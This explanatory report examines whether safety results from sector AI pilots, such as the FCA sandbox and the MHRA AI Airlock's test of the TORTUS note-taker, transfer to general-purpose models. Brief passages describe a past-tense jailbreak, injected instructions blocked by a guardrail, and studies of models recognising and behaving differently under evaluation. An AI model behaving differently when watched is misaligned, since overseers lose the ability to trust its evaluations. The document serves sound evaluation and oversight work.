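# Can safety lessons from sector AI pilots transfer to general-purpose models?

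## What sector pilots test, and what a general-purpose model changes

A sector pilot is a time-limited trial of an AI product in one industry, which a regulator or an industry body runs or monitors. Each pilot usually covers the products, customers and laws of its own field. But many of these products now use the same few general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which firms in every industry build into what they sell. A bank and a hospital supplier may therefore be testing two products that contain the same model, under two regulators who seldom share findings. Whether either can use what the other learns depends on what a pilot tests and which part of the AI product the result applies to.

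### The regulatory sandbox

The most formal sort of pilot is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision, with guidance and sometimes relaxed rules. Sources differ on whether sandboxes relax rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes participating firms as obtaining a waiver from particular legal provisions. A later OECD post, *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, notes that no definition is universally accepted. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warns applicants in its guide, *Regulatory Sandbox*, that the scheme does not exempt them from regulation. Some sandboxes therefore relax very little, but in all of them a regulator supervises a limited test.

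The name "sandbox" comes from software development, where programmers run untried code in an enclosed environment so that it cannot damage the rest of the system. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the regulatory idea to Sir Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of new drugs. The FCA announced its sandbox for financial technology, or fintech, in 2015, and Ahern dates the first working version to 2016. Other financial regulators quickly copied it. By late 2020 there were 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, according to World Bank figures reported by the OECD.

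Sandboxes then spread to AI. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology in January 2025, 31 of them national schemes aimed at AI, and found little collaboration between sectors. The European Union's AI Act will add more, since it requires every member state to have at least one by 2 August 2027. *MARLA* (2026) notes that lawmakers moved this deadline back from 2026.

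To enter the FCA's regulatory sandbox, a firm has to show that its product is new, that consumers would gain from it, and that it needs a live test. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a product that fits easily into the existing rules is a poor candidate. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff take two or three weeks for an initial review, and a panel of senior decision-makers then takes another eight to twelve. A successful firm gets a case officer and agrees a testing plan with safeguards. If it needs a licence, it receives a restricted one that covers only the agreed test. Testing usually lasts about six months, after which the firm leaves the sandbox. It must send the FCA a final report within three months and can apply to have the restrictions on its licence lifted.

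During the test, the FCA has several tools besides the restricted licence. It can explain how it would interpret a rule in the firm's case. It can give informal guidance, which the firm follows at its own risk because the FCA may change its mind. It can waive or modify one of its own rules, but not national or international law. If none of these tools is suitable, it can promise in writing not to take disciplinary action over the test. That promise ends with the test and does not affect the firm's liability to its customers.

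The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes other schemes, with cohorts of four to twenty organisations and testing periods from three months to two years. The supervisor often writes a closing report, which may be made public or shared only with other parts of government. Some "operational" sandboxes give firms data and a controlled place to work with it, but no legal relief. A sector pilot need not be a sandbox in any of these senses, since an industry body with no power to waive rules can still organise a trial.

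Legal scholars disagree about how well sandboxes work, but they are designed to test one firm's product, used according to a set plan by a small number of customers for a few months. The FCA discourages applications "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement". Completing the test does not certify the product, let alone its components.

### The model and the application

Testing only one product does little harm when a regulator is assessing a payments service, because the product is almost everything the regulator wants to know about. An AI product is different when it relies mainly on a model that comes from another company and is also used in hundreds of unrelated products.

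The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a product is made. A developer first trains a model on a very large and varied body of text, images or other data, which takes weeks or months. The developer then refines the model, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, usually specialised, set of examples. Before customers can use the model, someone has to combine it with other software, and the report calls this combination an AI system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other functions. The company that builds the system may not be the one that trained the model.

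Here, "application" means the finished product, the model together with its instructions, data sources, filters and human checks. A guardrail is a filter that blocks or corrects unwanted inputs to the model or outputs from it.

Selling one model to many industries is common. According to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has produced tailored versions of its model Claude for health care, financial services and the life sciences. In *Claude for Financial Services*, Anthropic also invites firms to build their own applications for underwriting, compliance and customer service.

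Suppose a clinic, a bank and a news outlet each buy a product from a different supplier, and all three suppliers built their products on the same model.

| Layer | Clinic's note-taker | Bank's chatbot | News assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same | The same | The same |
| Instructions | Turn the consultation into a note and add nothing | Answer questions about the bank's products; give no investment advice | Answer readers' questions from the outlet's own articles |
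| Retrieved data | The patient's record, a list of medicines | Product terms, the customer's account | The archive |
| Guardrail | Flags any dose that is not in the recording | Blocks other customers' details and anything like advice | Compares quotations with the archive |
| Human review | A doctor reads and signs every note | Staff step in if the customer asks | An editor samples answers afterwards |

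Suppose the model sometimes adds a plausible detail that isn't in its source. In the clinic, it writes down a dose that nobody mentioned, the guardrail flags it, and the doctor deletes it. In the bank, it tells a customer that a fee will be refunded, and the customer sees the message immediately because no filter checks for false promises. In the newsroom, a check removes an invented quotation but misses an invented paraphrase. Three pilots that counted the errors reaching patients, customers and readers would get three different figures, and none would be the rate at which the model invents details.

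In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) distinguishes severity from risk. Severity describes the model's behaviour in general, and depends on how harmful a response is and how easily a user can obtain it. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question is therefore more severe than one that requires elaborate trickery. Risk arises when that behaviour interacts with particular users, institutions and information. A tester can estimate severity, but not risk, without knowing where the model will be used.

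Experiments on models support the gap between the layers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) points out that most safety benchmarks test a bare model, with no filters or other components around it. It also cites earlier work in which small changes to an application's standing instructions, or just to their length, weakened its safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the test uses, for example, multiple choice or open answers. Surrounding software that kept a task's content intact reduced safety less than might be expected. Software that broke up the task's structure could reduce safety, by amounts that varied widely among the six models, so a good score for the bare model doesn't show that the system around it is safe.

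It is also difficult to draw conclusions about a model from the application built on it, and this matters more for sector pilots because they observe the application. If the clinic's notes turn out well, the reason may be the model, the guardrail or a conscientious doctor, and the overall result does not show how much each contributed. To learn something about the model, the testers would have to record its output before anyone corrected it, or remove parts of the application and see what changes.

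Researchers disagree about which layer of auditing deserves the most effort. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate audits of the company that makes a model, of the model before release, and of each application, with the findings of one audit feeding into the others. It argues for all three because a model's risks are hard to judge apart from its use, while application audits alone cannot keep up with models whose abilities grow ever more general. Pinacho-Davidson accepts the layers but would put most of the work into applications, because outsiders can see very little inside the developer, whereas an application has known users, logs that an auditor can inspect, and a jurisdiction. This fairly describes where regulators have power today, but if everyone audits only applications, a clinic and a bank may each have to discover the same fault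 in a model. Pinacho-Davidson does keep a general test of the model as a first step, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

### Four kinds of lesson

A lesson transfers when it holds, or is still useful, outside the setting where it was learned. A sector pilot can teach a fact about one product, a fact about the underlying model, a method of testing, or something about the rules. Even when these lessons come from the same pilot, some can apply much more widely than others, so we need to ask separately whether each one transfers.

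Pilots are set up to find facts about a product. The share of notes in which the note-taker left out an allergy, for example, is a fact about one combination of model, instructions, data and reviewing doctors. It may well hold in a second clinic that uses the product in the same way. But we can infer almost nothing from it about the bank, and it may stop being true even in the first clinic if the supplier rewrites the instructions.

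A fact about the model could apply much more widely. If the tendency to fill silences comes from the model, the bank and the news outlet have reason to check for it as soon as the clinic reports it. They also have reason to worry about correlated failure, meaning errors that affect many users or institutions together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. Such facts are harder to establish because a pilot tests the model only through the application. They also go out of date because developers keep adjusting their models after release, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so any report of a finding needs to include the exact model version.

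Sometimes a pilot's numerical result is useless elsewhere, but the method that produced it can be reused. Say the clinic had two doctors independently compare a sample of notes with the recordings and mark every addition and omission. The bank can use the same procedure, with compliance staff checking answers against the product terms. The method is harder to apply to the news assistant. When a reader asks why a government fell, there may be no single document to check the answer against, and adapting the method would take more than replacing the reviewers.

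Sandboxes are officially meant to yield lessons about the rules, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) summarises the OECD's view that they should supply evidence for reform as well as test products. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, by Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three levels at which such lessons can have an effect under the EU's AI Act: engineers' technical practice, the standards that spell out a law's requirements, and the law itself. In fintech, according to the OECD, regulators have issued guidance on how to read existing law more often than they have changed it.

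A clinic's pilot might reveal that nobody is obliged to tell the clinic when the supplier switches to a new version of the model. A banking regulator could check its own rules for the same gap. Other lessons depend on laws that only one sector has. Under medical device law, the rules and evidence that apply to a product depend on its intended purpose, which its maker declares. The note-taker's maker can do this, but the model underneath has no single purpose to declare, and a lesson about how to word the declaration would not help the newsroom. Exemptions from the rules are also limited to the jurisdiction that grants them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with a waiver from Utah's AI sandbox has no protection in California.

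## When a result in one setting supports a claim about another

Suppose the clinic's pilot produces a failure rate, such as the share of notes that contained an error, and the bank wants to know what that figure means for its chatbot. The answer depends on the pilot's external validity, which is the degree to which its result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Because the result is a failure rate, we can work out what has to be true for it to apply elsewhere, and how wrong it could be if those conditions aren't met.

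### Failure rates and the mix of cases

AI products fail more often on some kinds of input than on others. Let x stand for a kind of input, r(x) for the failure rate on that kind, and P_new(x) for its share of all inputs in the new setting. Then:

Risk in the new setting = Σₓ P_new(x) × r(x)

In words, we multiply the failure rate on each kind of input by how common that kind is, and add up the results. The bank can often estimate how common each kind is without a trial, by counting the questions its customers already ask, but it needs the pilot for r(x), the failure rate on each kind. The pilot can supply r(x) only if that rate is the same in both settings and the pilot included every kind of input that the new setting contains.

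A hypothetical product fails on 1% of routine cases and 10% of hard ones. The last column adds a kind of use that the pilot never tested, which makes up 5% of the total.

| Kind of case | Failure rate | Share in the pilot | Share in a new setting | Share if 5% of use is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 90% | 40% | 38% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 60% | 57% |
| Never tested | Unknown | 0% | 0% | 5% |
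| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.9%** | **6.4%** | **6.08% to 11.08%** |

The product fails in 6.4% of cases in the new setting, more than three times the pilot's average of 1.9%, although it is no worse at either routine or hard cases. Anyone who knows only the pilot's average will badly underestimate the risk, which can be calculated from the separate rates for routine and hard cases. Pilots would therefore be more useful to other sectors if they published their results by kind of case.

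The untested 5% of inputs is harder to account for. The overall failure rate would be 6.08% (95% of 6.4%) if the product never fails on those inputs, and 11.08% if it always does. Further testing on routine and hard cases won't narrow that range. A product is unlikely to fail on every unfamiliar input, but the bank would need evidence from outside the pilot to estimate how often it will.

### Deciding what stays the same

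The formula is a simple case of a general theory by two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*. They define "transportability" as a licence to apply causal effects from an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. In their opening example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect in every age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can keep the Los Angeles results for each age and weight them by New York's ages:

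P_NY(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(y | do(x), z) × P_NY(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means that the experimenter assigns treatment x instead of letting people choose it. If we replace age with the kind of input, and the outcome with failure, we get the formula for the bank. (The letters differ: z here does the job that x did above.)

Demographers have used this sort of reweighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim are more interested in what justifies assuming that the effect at each age is the same in both cities, and their next example shows how that assumption can fail. Here z is language proficiency, which varies with age but doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome, and the researchers have no record of anyone's age. Proficiency differs between the two cities. If that is only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, and the cities have the same age distribution,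 the overall Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the researchers have to adjust the result. The data fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know something about the cities to choose the right calculation.

"Hard" could be a misleading label in the same way. Suppose the clinic's testers count every long conversation as hard. Long consultations may involve patients with several illnesses, and the note-taker may fail because it confuses their medicines. At the bank, long conversations may come from annoyed customers who repeat themselves. A 10% failure rate on long consultations would then be almost useless to the bank. A category based on the cause of the failure, such as "the source does not contain the answer", is more likely to mean the same thing in a clinic, a bank and a newsroom.

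Settings can differ even within one industry. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites work by Zech and colleagues (2018) on software that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The software's performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that the models could use hospital-specific information.

Pearl and Bareinboim also consider cases in which the treatment changes z, as when a drug changes a patient's cholesterol. The weights then have to describe the population after treatment. AI products often change their own inputs in a similar way. Once customers find that the chatbot can explain a fee, they may start asking it about mortgages, and the bank's old call records will give the wrong share for each type of question. Mukundan and colleagues point out that in open-ended conversation, what a user types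 next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's own choices. Future conversations may therefore not follow the distribution of inputs that an evaluator specifies.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the experiment's population and the new one. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it is the same in both. If researchers mark every mechanism, they can learn nothing about the new population from the experiment. Otherwise, a set of rules determines whether they can calculate the effect in the new population and which data they need.

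By one account, scientists usually list threats to a result and avoid stating the assumptions that would justify extending it, because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". A pilot report can do the same by saying only that "these results may not generalise", which is hard to criticise but doesn't tell readers where the results should hold. A report on a clinic's AI note-taking tool could instead state that the error rate should hold wherever the conversation is in English and a doctor reads every note. A second clinic could then check whether it meets those conditions.

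### One model with different failure rates

A pilot usually measures r(x) for one application, and another application can have a different r(x) even with the same model. Suppose the model invents a detail in 10% of hard cases, both in the clinic and in the bank. The clinic's doctors catch nine out of ten inventions, so 1% of hard cases end with an error in the finished note. The bank sends answers without checking them, so all 10% reach customers. The 10% rate, rather than the 1%, might help the bank, but the clinic will know it only if it recorded the model's output before the doctors corrected it.

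Mukundan and colleagues apply this reasoning to randomised trials. When a trial shows that AI assistance improves diagnosis, the result supports the tested combination of model, clinicians and workflow, not the model on its own.

People using a model can also get worse results than the model gets alone. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), which Mukundan and colleagues describe, 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. Those with access to a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models had performed strongly when tested alone. Some participants gave the model incomplete information, and some did not follow good advice. A bank that knew only how a model performed alone would therefore still have to test it with customers.

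The pilot must also have measured the right outcome. A trial may show that AI summaries save doctors time, but as Mukundan and colleagues note, this does not establish that the summaries preserve clinical meaning. Such a trial gives no value for r(x) if the concern is that summaries distort that meaning.

### How much a clean test proves

So far the example has treated r(x) as known, but a pilot can only estimate it from a limited number of cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines this problem for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur sets out three requirements for drawing conclusions about real use from any safety test. Statistical sufficiency means the test is large enough to separate a real difference from chance. Distributional validity means its inputs represent those the model will receive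 in use. Structural generalization means good performance extends beyond the test examples, so that a pass reflects a safety property and not just familiarity with those examples.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how many trials a test with no failures needs for statistical sufficiency. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. By Kaur's exact figures, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Meeting the same standard takes 2,995 trials for a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

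A result with no failures is even weaker evidence about a setting with a different mix of cases. If 300 trials followed the pilot's mix in the table, only 30 were hard cases. No failures in those 30 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% on hard cases. In the new setting, where 60% of cases are hard, those cases alone could produce an overall failure rate of nearly 6%, above the 1% limit that applies only to the pilot's mix.

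The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, and cases in a pilot seldom are. If twelve doctors each contribute 25 notes, the notes from one doctor will tend to succeed or fail together because each doctor has their own habits of speech. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 notes per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 notes provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a result with no failures less informative.

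What testers count also matters. The documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The share of responses that were harmful is therefore missing, and that is the rate that affects users. A clinical pilot can have the same problem if it reports the share of patients with an error but not the share of notes with one.

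Clean tests still have value, and Kaur argues against critics who treat them as worthless. The comparison is between two models, one with half the other's harm rate. When the higher rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence that the tested model is the safer one. A run with a single harm also favours the safer model, though less strongly, because the riskier one would produce about five on average. When the higher rate is 0.1%, a single harm favours the riskier model, and this evidence is 1.7 times as strong as the evidence a clean run gives for the safer one.

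A harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it, but no number of clean trials can show that a model is incapable. Evidence of failure should therefore transfer to other settings more readily than evidence of safety. For example, a bank that uses the same model as a clinic learns more if the clinic finds the model inventing doses than if it finds no invented doses.

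How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Kaur's calculation, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs 915 clean trials to judge between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. A regulator who considers it ten times as bad needs 458. A hospital regulator and a media regulator could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same clean test of the same model.

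More trials cannot make up for unrepresentative inputs. Kaur considers a model that fails only on a type of request that is very rare in the test and very common in real use. It would probably show no failures in the test, however unsafe it is in practice. Without an assumption about how test requests relate to real ones, zero failures in the test places no limit on failures in use.

Kaur also compared two publicly available safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. The mismatch may be less of a fault in tests for deliberate attacks, since the queries came from ordinary users and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

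### The evaluation gap

Experience with AI models gives further reason not to rely on test scores alone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", where performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

A model's test results may not predict how it will behave in another setting, for three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. For example, a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark may not predict how a model behaves with real users. Testers also can't foresee every way a model might fail. In one case, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

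Two examples concern behaviour with real users. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A company could easily make such a change when it adapts a model for customer service, and benchmark scores might not reveal the harm. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

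A live pilot should reduce this gap because it involves real users doing real work. In the AI Airlock, a British medical pilot, virtual and live results differed, which is a reason to prefer live testing where it is safe. But live testing narrows the gap mainly for the pilot's own setting, and the firms that take part may not be typical of those that later use the product.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles while working as agents, which carry out long tasks with some independence. All six had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose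 of the evaluation changed its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. Regulators therefore can't correct for the evaluation gap by adding a fixed safety margin to every test result, since they may not know whether a test overstates or understates a model's safety.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits of its model Mythos 5.2, this recognition shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

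### Model updates and explicit boundaries

The formula also assumes that the new setting uses the product the pilot tested, which may no longer be true after the supplier updates the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version during a trial, because an update halfway through makes it unclear what caused the results. It advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", not about AI in general. If a company keeps its model closed, other researchers need records of the prompts, settings and outputs to repeat the work.

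Keeping the model version fixed protects the trial, but the clinic may receive a new version the week after the trial ends. The clinic could keep a sample of the pilot's cases and rerun them after each update. If the model did worse, the clinic would know that the old failure rate no longer held. If it did equally well, the clinic would be reassured only about the kinds of case in the sample, because the update might have introduced a failure on some other kind. The sample would also lose its value if it became public and developers tuned their models to it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access.

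Because settings can differ in so many ways, Mukundan and colleagues argue that regulators should require explicit boundaries on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a test result covers. The institution would have to produce evidence connecting its tests to those boundaries. This would form part of a document they call a Validity Case, in which an institution states a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. If the evidence were too weak, the institution might have to restrict the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it had already made.

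Boundaries are much easier to draw around a narrow job like note-taking, where the inputs are fairly predictable, than around a general chatbot. For a chatbot, Mukundan and colleagues accept that testers may have to examine a range of plausible scenarios and make more limited claims. Strict boundaries could also be expensive if every sector responded by repeating every test. Pearl and Bareinboim's work suggests a cheaper approach, in which testers can apply a result across a boundary if they identify what has to stay the same and have good reason to believe that it does.

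The clinic might limit its claims about the note-taker to English-language consultations with one adult patient, a named model version, and a doctor who reads every note. A second clinic that meets those conditions could start from the first clinic's failure rates and adjust for its own mix of patients. A children's clinic would need new trials with children, but it might be able to reuse the results for background noise and unclear speech if it had reason to think those problems affected the software in the same way. The bank meets almost none of these conditions. It could use the clinic's record of the model's output before doctors corrected it to decide which failures to look for, but it would have to measure for itself how often they occur.

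## Health pilots: what the UK's AI Airlock found

TORTUS, which clinicians in the UK use to write up consultations, is a real counterpart to the clinic's AI note-taker. In 2025 and 2026 its maker tested it in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Software counts as a medical device in the UK if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The MHRA opened the Airlock in 2024 because its device rules, which date from 2002, were largely written for products that behave the same way every time. Products built on general-purpose models often vary in how they behave.

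### How the Airlock tests products

The pilot phase ran from April 2024 to March 2025. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) puts the number of applications at about 40, while Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) gives 36. The agency chose five products, but one firm became insolvent and only four products finished. Phase 2 ran until March 2026, and the agency chose seven products from 51 applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Small and very small firms submitted about three quarters of those applications, and only 14% of the products were already on the market.

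The Airlock runs tests in three settings. In a simulation, regulators, clinicians, patients and engineers discuss scenarios in a workshop. In a virtual test, the maker runs the product on controlled data. In a real-world test, the product runs where people would use it, but its output does not affect anyone's care. The MHRA points out that this is not a clinical investigation, the formal study that a maker carries out on patients.

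Four of the seven Phase 2 products went only to a workshop. For the other three, the MHRA helped frame the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the makers ran every virtual and real-world test and analysed the results themselves. Their accounts appear in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), with a notice that the accounts are not the agency's policy. TORTUS, one of the makers, published an unflattering result about one of its own safeguards, which is some reassurance but not the same as an outside test.

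### The pilot phase

The clearest numbers from the pilot phase come from a test of SmartGuideline, an AutoMedica tool that answers doctors' questions from official British clinical guidelines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a trusted collection and the model writes an answer from them. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which they were using. Evaluators found 23 hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in 436 answers from ChatGPT-4o and none in 436 answers from SmartGuideline.

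By the rule of three, zero cases in 436 questions is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.7%. The comparison also makes ChatGPT-4o look a little worse than it should, because only seven of its 23 cases involved factual errors, according to MHRA's breakdown. Others gave correct information that did not match the underlying source, or cited the wrong guideline, and some answers had more than one fault. An early version of SmartGuideline gave no usable answer to 35 of 413 questions, because its strict safety rules made it handle unfamiliar wording poorly. The later version gave no usable answer to five of 436.

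These figures are for one application, but basing a model's answers on trusted documents could also help a bank, which has its own product terms to search.

Philips, the medical technology company, was developing a feature that writes the summary section of a radiology report. To test it, Philips used a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model that produces text, to write 4,000 artificial reports. It then used an LLM to grade the feature's summaries. Two radiologists each checked 70 of the grades, and they agreed with the LLM's score for accuracy in 105 of 140 judgements and for completeness in 91. The LLM also gave higher marks to summaries that recommended a next step, even when the radiologists thought the recommendation was inappropriate. Two of the Phase 2 tests used one model to grade another, and any industry that does the same could have this problem.

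OncoFlow prepares cancer cases for hospital meetings, and its pilot examined how to explain a model's output to clinicians. Of the 16 clinicians surveyed, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important. The fourth product, FAMOS, monitors other companies' AI in hospitals, and the main finding from its pilot concerns the people who check that AI.

### TORTUS and its two safeguards

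TORTUS transcribes a consultation, and an LLM turns the transcript into a clinical note or letter. The clinician has to review the text before it enters the patient's record. During the consultation, the clinician can also type extra information into a "context box".

The product has two safeguards. The Context Guardrail checks what the clinician types and blocks instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request to add the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The Shell compares the draft note with the transcript and the typed context, removes or rewrites anything that neither supports, and then checks the rewritten text.

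To measure errors, the company split each note into short chunks and looked for support for each chunk in the transcript or typed context. It calls the share of supported chunks "precision". It then asked another LLM, GPT-5.2, whether each unsupported chunk would lead someone to make or change a diagnosis, would lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine, or could plausibly affect a clinical decision in any other way. If any of these applied, the chunk counted as out of scope, and so did the whole note. One note in the virtual tests stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who believed it might not consider a lung disease that asbestos causes.

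The virtual tests used simulated consultations, most of them from public collections. The testers added typed text to each one, including instructions meant to divert the system from its task. For the live tests, the company built a "shadow" copy of TORTUS that processed real consultations with each safeguard switched on or off. The copy kept no patient data and did not alter the note the clinician saw.

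| The Shell | Context Guardrail | Virtual notes with out-of-scope content | Live notes with out-of-scope content | Precision in live notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% | 0.970 |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% | 0.971 |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% | 0.990 |
| On | On | 10% | 20% | 0.989 |

In its programme report, MHRA attributes the fall from 39% to 20% to having guardrails active, but also reports that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in live use. These statements are compatible because "guardrails" in the first one covers both safeguards, and The Shell accounted for nearly all of the reduction. With The Shell alone, the live figure was 17%, slightly lower than with both.

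The Context Guardrail probably did not cause the fall from 39% to 30% in the share of notes affected when it was the only guardrail on. The company ran its significance test on a different measure, the share of chunks affected within each note, which barely moved, from 2.9% to 2.8%. The guardrail can also act only when a clinician has typed something, which happened in 15% of the live consultations. To lower the overall figure by nine points, it would have had to clean up more than half of those notes, but clinicians rarely typed anything it was designed to stop.

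The Context Guardrail may still work as well against a real attack as it did in the virtual tests. The frequency of attacks differed, which is an example of the mix of inputs changing between settings. A bank with a public chatbot might face many more manipulation attempts than a clinic does, and could get more use from this safeguard.

Notes with a precision of 0.989 could still have out-of-scope content one time in five, because precision counts chunks and each note has many. If a note had 20 chunks and each had a 1.1% chance of being unsupported, about 20% of notes would contain at least one unsupported chunk. A buyer who saw only the precision score could easily think the product made far fewer mistakes than it did. Precision also doesn't measure omissions, so a note that left out an allergy could still score 1.0.

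The out-of-scope figures also need some caution. Most of the flagged content fell under the third question put to GPT-5.2, which is very broad. In the virtual tests with both safeguards on, 0.3% of notes had content affecting a diagnosis and 1% had content affecting a prescription. The company had hoped to write the questions with clinicians and regulators at the workshop and have clinicians apply them to sample notes. Instead, it wrote them later and used an LLM to apply them. The 39% is best read as the share of notes containing something a doctor ought to catch, and many of those notes would probably have done no harm.

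The percentages apply to TORTUS, with its own instructions, templates and users. The 39% comes closest to describing the model itself, because the company measured it with both safeguards off and before any doctor had corrected the note. But we can't tell how much that figure would change if another company used the same model with different instructions.

The method should transfer much better than the numbers. Switching each safeguard on and off separately, on real inputs and without affecting anyone, shows which parts of an application make it safer. A bank could test its chatbot this way and might find, as TORTUS did, that a safeguard that did very well in an adversarial test made no measurable difference in ordinary use.

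### Intended purpose and a model that can do almost anything

The content in those notes was out of scope because TORTUS is intended to produce clinical documents without replacing a professional's decisions on diagnosis or treatment. On that basis, its maker has certified it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, without an outside assessment.

Regulating a product by its declared purpose works well for a thermometer, which measures temperature and does little else. An LLM can write a diagnosis as easily as a summary, and the MHRA notes that a disclaimer doesn't stop a model from producing content outside its purpose. The maker therefore has to restrict the model through instructions, filters and human review. TORTUS's tests show how hard that can be, even when the product has a narrow job and the maker is trying to keep it to that job.

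Under the MHRA's guidance, a product's class depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a hallucinated diagnosis is treated as a fault to control, not as one of the product's functions. If the maker deliberately added a feature that suggested diagnoses, the product's purpose would change, and probably its class. TORTUS's maker argues in the MHRA's case study report that intention alone may not be enough to classify LLM products, since a doctor may act on an accidental diagnosis just as on a deliberate one. That is a fair point about risk, but if faults could change a product's class, regulators would have to decide how many faults it takes, and neither the company nor the workshop proposed a number.

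Numan, an online health company, approached the same boundary from the other side. Patients in its weight-loss programme can chat with an AI coach called Nu, which Numan regards as a wellbeing product and not a medical device. For the Airlock, Numan described four versions of Nu:

- a coach that gives general advice on diet, exercise and habits
- one that also uses the patient's weight, sleep and activity data
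- one that also discusses blood test results that a clinician has reviewed
- one that also remembers earlier conversations and combines everything it knows about the patient

Workshop participants were comfortable treating general advice as wellbeing support, but much less so when Nu explained a patient's own blood results. Memory added to their concern. No single feature determined whether they considered Nu a medical device. Personalisation alone did not make it one in their eyes, but combining it with blood results and a clinical service changed how they saw the whole product. A company that adds features one at a time and assesses each separately could therefore end up with a medical device without intending to. The MHRA recommends periodic reviews of how features work together.

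Small changes in wording mattered too. Telling someone that their haemoglobin is low reports a result, while telling them that they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia sounds like a diagnosis, yet either might lead them to buy iron tablets. Memory raises a similar problem, because software that remembers a patient's symptoms to personalise a chat may be identical to software that monitors an illness.

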